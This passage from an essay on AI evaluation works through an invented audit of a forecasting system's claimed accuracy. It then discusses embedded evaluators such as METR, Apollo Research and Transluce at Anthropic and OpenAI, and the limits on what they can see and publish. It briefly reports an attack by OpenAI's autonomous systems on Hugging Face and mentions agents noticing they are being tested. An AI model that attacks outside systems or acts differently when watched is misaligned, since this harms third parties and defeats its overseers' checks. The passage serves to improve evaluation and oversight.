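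Developers can also justify claiming that an agent declines harmful tasks it could complete. Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 harmless office tasks. Testers then change one detail in each task so that the same steps would cause harm, for example by sending a payroll file to a stranger instead of the accountant. The agent declines 95 of the changed tasks, while an otherwise identical version without safety training completes 85 of them. The agent was therefore able to do most of the harmful tasks, and it didn't refuse everything. If the result holds up on new tasks, and the testers checked what the agent did as well as what it wrote, it is strong evidence of good behaviour on work of this kind.

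The complaint is fairer when critics are vague. Anyone can suggest that a good result might reflect inability, so a critic should say which test would settle the matter and accept its outcome. False alarms also do harm. If a developer withholds a useful biology model because of a high score on a written test, researchers lose its help, and perhaps no one is safer. A new trial with novices and current models would be a better basis for that decision than the written score or the results from 2025.

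## An attribution check, worked through on one claim

A critic who doubts that a system deserves credit for its score should be able to name the tests that would settle the question. For a forecasting system, most of these tests take little effort. In an invented example, a company announces that its AI system's error is 16% lower than a human crowd's. On 200 questions, the system's Brier score was 0.080 and the crowd's was 0.095 (lower is better). The crowd was a group of volunteers on a forecasting site, and the company averaged their answers. The system received a market price with each question, but the volunteers did not. The system also ran its model ten times, averaged the answers and recalibrated the average.

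### Auditing the score

An auditor first needs to know how large a lead luck could produce. The company could calculate this from its scores on each question, but a real comparison gives a rough estimate. When Dominus compared superforecasters with market prices on 57 ForecastBench questions, the 95% interval extended about 0.017 on either side of the estimated lead. With 200 questions it would extend about 0.017 × √(57/200), or 0.009. The company's lead of 0.015 would then have an interval from 0.006 to 0.024, which looks convincing.

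But according to the company's records, it tried 12 configurations of the system, with different prompts and settings, and announced the best. With this much noise, the best of 12 equally good configurations would typically look about 0.005 better than it really is. The auditor therefore has the company run the chosen configuration on 200 new questions. The crowd again scores 0.095, so the new questions are equally hard. The system scores 0.085, so its lead is now 0.010, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.019.

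The drop from 0.080 to 0.085 could itself be chance, but the second score is the one to report.

Next, the auditor measures how much each part of the system contributes. On the new questions, the ten runs average 0.092 when scored separately. Averaging their forecasts improves the score to 0.087, and recalibration improves it to 0.085. So of the 0.010 lead over the crowd, a single run accounts for 0.003, averaging for 0.005 and recalibration for 0.002. The company can fairly claim the 0.005 from averaging, because the crowd's score also comes from averaging, but it can't yet claim the 0.002 from recalibration, because nobody recalibrated the crowd's forecasts.

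Finally, the auditor scores the market price that the system saw. That price, submitted unchanged, would have scored 0.084, slightly better than the system's score after ten runs, averaging and recalibration.

| Claim | Lead on the new questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The full system beats the crowd | 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| The system beats the crowd when neither is recalibrated | 0.008 | −0.001 to 0.017 |
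| A single run beats the crowd | 0.003 | −0.006 to 0.012 |
| The full system beats the price in its prompt | −0.001 | −0.010 to 0.008 |

Only the first claim still holds, and only barely. The 16% falls to about 11%, with an interval from 1% to 20%. A one-line program that copies the price would also have beaten the crowd, by 0.011, so that claim is not evidence that the system can forecast.

The audit also doesn't rule out that the system can forecast. It might do well without the price, or combining its forecasts with the price in a better way might draw useful information from their disagreements. To find out, the company has to run the system with the price hidden. If it scored about 0.095, it would have matched the crowd without seeing the crowd's price. If it scored 0.20, nearly all of its accuracy with the price visible came from the price.

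More questions would also help, up to a point. At this level of noise, it would take about 680 questions for a true lead of 0.005 to be two standard errors above zero, and about 17,000 for a lead of 0.001. Nobody will settle whether the system is 0.001 worse than the price, so the company shouldn't try.

An honest headline would be, "On 200 new questions, our system was about as accurate as the market prices we gave it (0.085 against 0.084), and probably more accurate than a volunteer crowd that didn't see the prices (0.095). We have not yet tested it without the prices." This is less exciting than "16% less error" but more useful to a customer. Customers who can look up the prices have little reason to buy the system, and those whose questions have no market should wait for the test without prices.

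### What to report

The audit needed seven kinds of information. The costs in the table are based on an assumed price of $1.40 per question, the same as for the best bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, so one pass through 200 questions costs $280.

| What to report | Cost in the example | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: prices, search results and their dates | Almost nothing | The developer |
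| Number of tries per question and of variants tested | Almost nothing, if the developer kept a log | The developer, or an inspector who can see the log |
| Simple baselines at equal cost | Minutes for copying the price; up to $280 for an ordinary model with the same budget | Anyone with the questions and prices |
| Results with parts removed | Nothing for single runs and unadjusted averages, if the developer saved them; $280 for a run without the price | The developer, or anyone if the code is public |
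| The human side: who took part, what they saw, when they answered and how their answers were combined | Almost nothing to describe; a new panel is probably the most expensive item here | Whoever ran the human comparison |
| Intervals | A few lines of code | Anyone with the scores on each question |
| A test on new tasks | $280, plus weeks or months until the questions resolve | The developer or a tournament organiser |

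The company can save time by running the versions with and without the price on the same new questions. Running the second version after the outcomes are known would cost the same but would risk leaking those outcomes to it.

For an agent benchmark, the inputs include the agent's tools and internet access, and the simple baselines are a null agent and a plain model with the same budget. The interval should cover variation between runs as well as between tasks. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems, in which an agent's single-run score varied by up to six percentage points depending on the run chosen. In their own repeated runs of Agents' Last Exam, 18% to 46% of tasks had unstable results, depending on the agent. Benchmark organisers can run most of the other checks if they save each agent's steps and final output along with the grading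 program. Sediqin and colleagues print their findings beside the original score and leave the score unchanged, so readers can ignore any check they disagree with.

A developer might make the safety claim that its agent took no harmful action in 200 tests. Even if the tests were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or one harmful action in every 67 tasks. The baselines should be an agent too weak to do the harm and one that refuses everything. The most useful part to remove is the safety training, because if the agent still does nothing harmful without it, the result can't be credited to the training. "Inputs" should include any clue that the agent was being tested, and "variants" should include the most harmful version that anyone could obtain. A misuse claim also needs a comparison with what a person could do without the agent. The new tasks should resemble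 the agent's real work, including its work inside the company before release.

### Existing standards

Researchers have already proposed parts of this list. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers agent benchmarks, and all ten benchmarks they examined had gaps in reporting. Dominus recommends that ForecastBench show the copying baseline on its leaderboard, and complains that tests in other fields omit such baselines too. For example, some medical tests give the model the relevant guideline but don't report the score it would get by repeating that guideline.

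ForecastBench already follows much of the list. It publishes its code, the prices it showed and its own models' results with and without them, although anonymous entrants don't have to disclose how they used the price. But the Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard, which covers forecasts made without the price. If it does, it should keep publishing its models' results with and without the price, because they are the best evidence of how much the price contributes.

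Official efforts have concentrated on who does the checking. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But in September, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what evaluators working inside a company should see or report. OpenAI made a similar point two months later, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

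The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out minimum operating conditions for evaluators. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, promises a report that documents its working conditions under AEF-1. It will also list what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Evaluators can report their own inputs this way with very little effort.

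### Checks that need inside access

An outsider could repeat much of the audit of the forecasting company. Anyone with the questions can score the price, and any customer can give the system new questions. But there is no public record of the 11 rejected configurations, and only the company knows what was in its model's training data.

Safety claims depend even more on information inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model will miss risks that arise earlier. Its example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which it traces to a much earlier stage of development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place the model runs.

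#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff received equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

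Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

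In its first large report under this access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It considered both figures very uncertain. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

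Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's redaction rights for this report covered any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories it had announced. METR's work began in August, before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

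A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company would not give the committee the full report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

An evaluator's formal rights don't reliably predict how much it will be able to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, while the later team had seen much more. A company will want to keep more of the evidence secret when an evaluator has more useful access.

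Inside access can still change a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take METR's judgement partly on trust, but they have more reason to trust it than Anthropic's own account, because METR took no payment from the company apart from free use of the models for its work.

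#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its outside assessors. The access OpenAI gives is narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit what they can see. Transluce has six weeks and a handful of models, and says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

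Critics told NPR that this fell short of a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

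The limits on publication vary. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

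An inspector could often publish the fact most useful for attribution without revealing any secrets. Competitors would learn almost nothing from "The company tested 12 configurations and reported the best," but it changes how readers should interpret the score. Companies could agree in advance that inspectors may always publish such counts, even when the variants were internal-only models.

A forecasting company doesn't need an inspector to establish how many versions it tried if it gives its final configuration to a tournament organiser before the questions open. The organiser only has to make sure that the company doesn't enter several versions and report only the best one.

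### Small teams, weak baselines and moving targets

Whether a small team can afford these checks depends on the system. The forecasting system is cheap to check. Running it with and without the price on 200 new questions would cost $560, and running an ordinary model with the same budget would add up to $280. Agent benchmarks can cost far more. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, so repeating it five times would cost around $95,000.

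Organisers can take over much of this work. ForecastBench would have to calculate the copying baseline only once for all 273 leaderboard entries, and a benchmark's developers can run a null agent for everyone. A team that can't afford repeated runs can still report its inputs and the number of variants it tried, and accurately make a more modest claim, such as that its agent solved 60 of 100 tasks in one run. The team needs the more expensive checks only if it wants to claim that its agent is better than someone else's.

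A more serious problem is that developers can choose a weak baseline. The invented company's score of 0.085 represents 66% less error than always answering 50%, 11% less than the crowd and 1% more than the price. All three comparisons are accurate, so the company can advertise the first and omit the others. The list should therefore require a comparison with the best simple rule that uses the system's own inputs, which here means copying the price. Developers can report other baselines beside it.

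Critics can abuse this freedom too. In this example, if a critic tries five equally good baselines and reports only the strongest, luck will make it look about 0.004 better than it is. That bias is nearly as large as the one the company got from its 12 configurations. Ideally, the organiser chooses the baselines in advance.

Once a baseline is public, developers will also try to beat it by any means available, including some that require no forecasting. On ForecastBench, the deadline-day price scored 0.0076 better than the older price in the prompt. If the gap were the same on the invented company's questions, a program that looked up the latest price would score about 0.076, beating both the copying baseline and the company's original 0.080.

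Testers should give the baseline the same improvements as the systems. If systems can search the web, the copying baseline should use the latest price they could have found, and if correcting prices for a known bias becomes routine, testers should correct the baseline too. This makes the standard harder over time, so each comparison needs a date. The deadline-day price scored 76.3 points on ForecastBench's index in April 2026 but 72.3 by August, so an entry listed at 75 points would have been behind the market in April and ahead of it in August.
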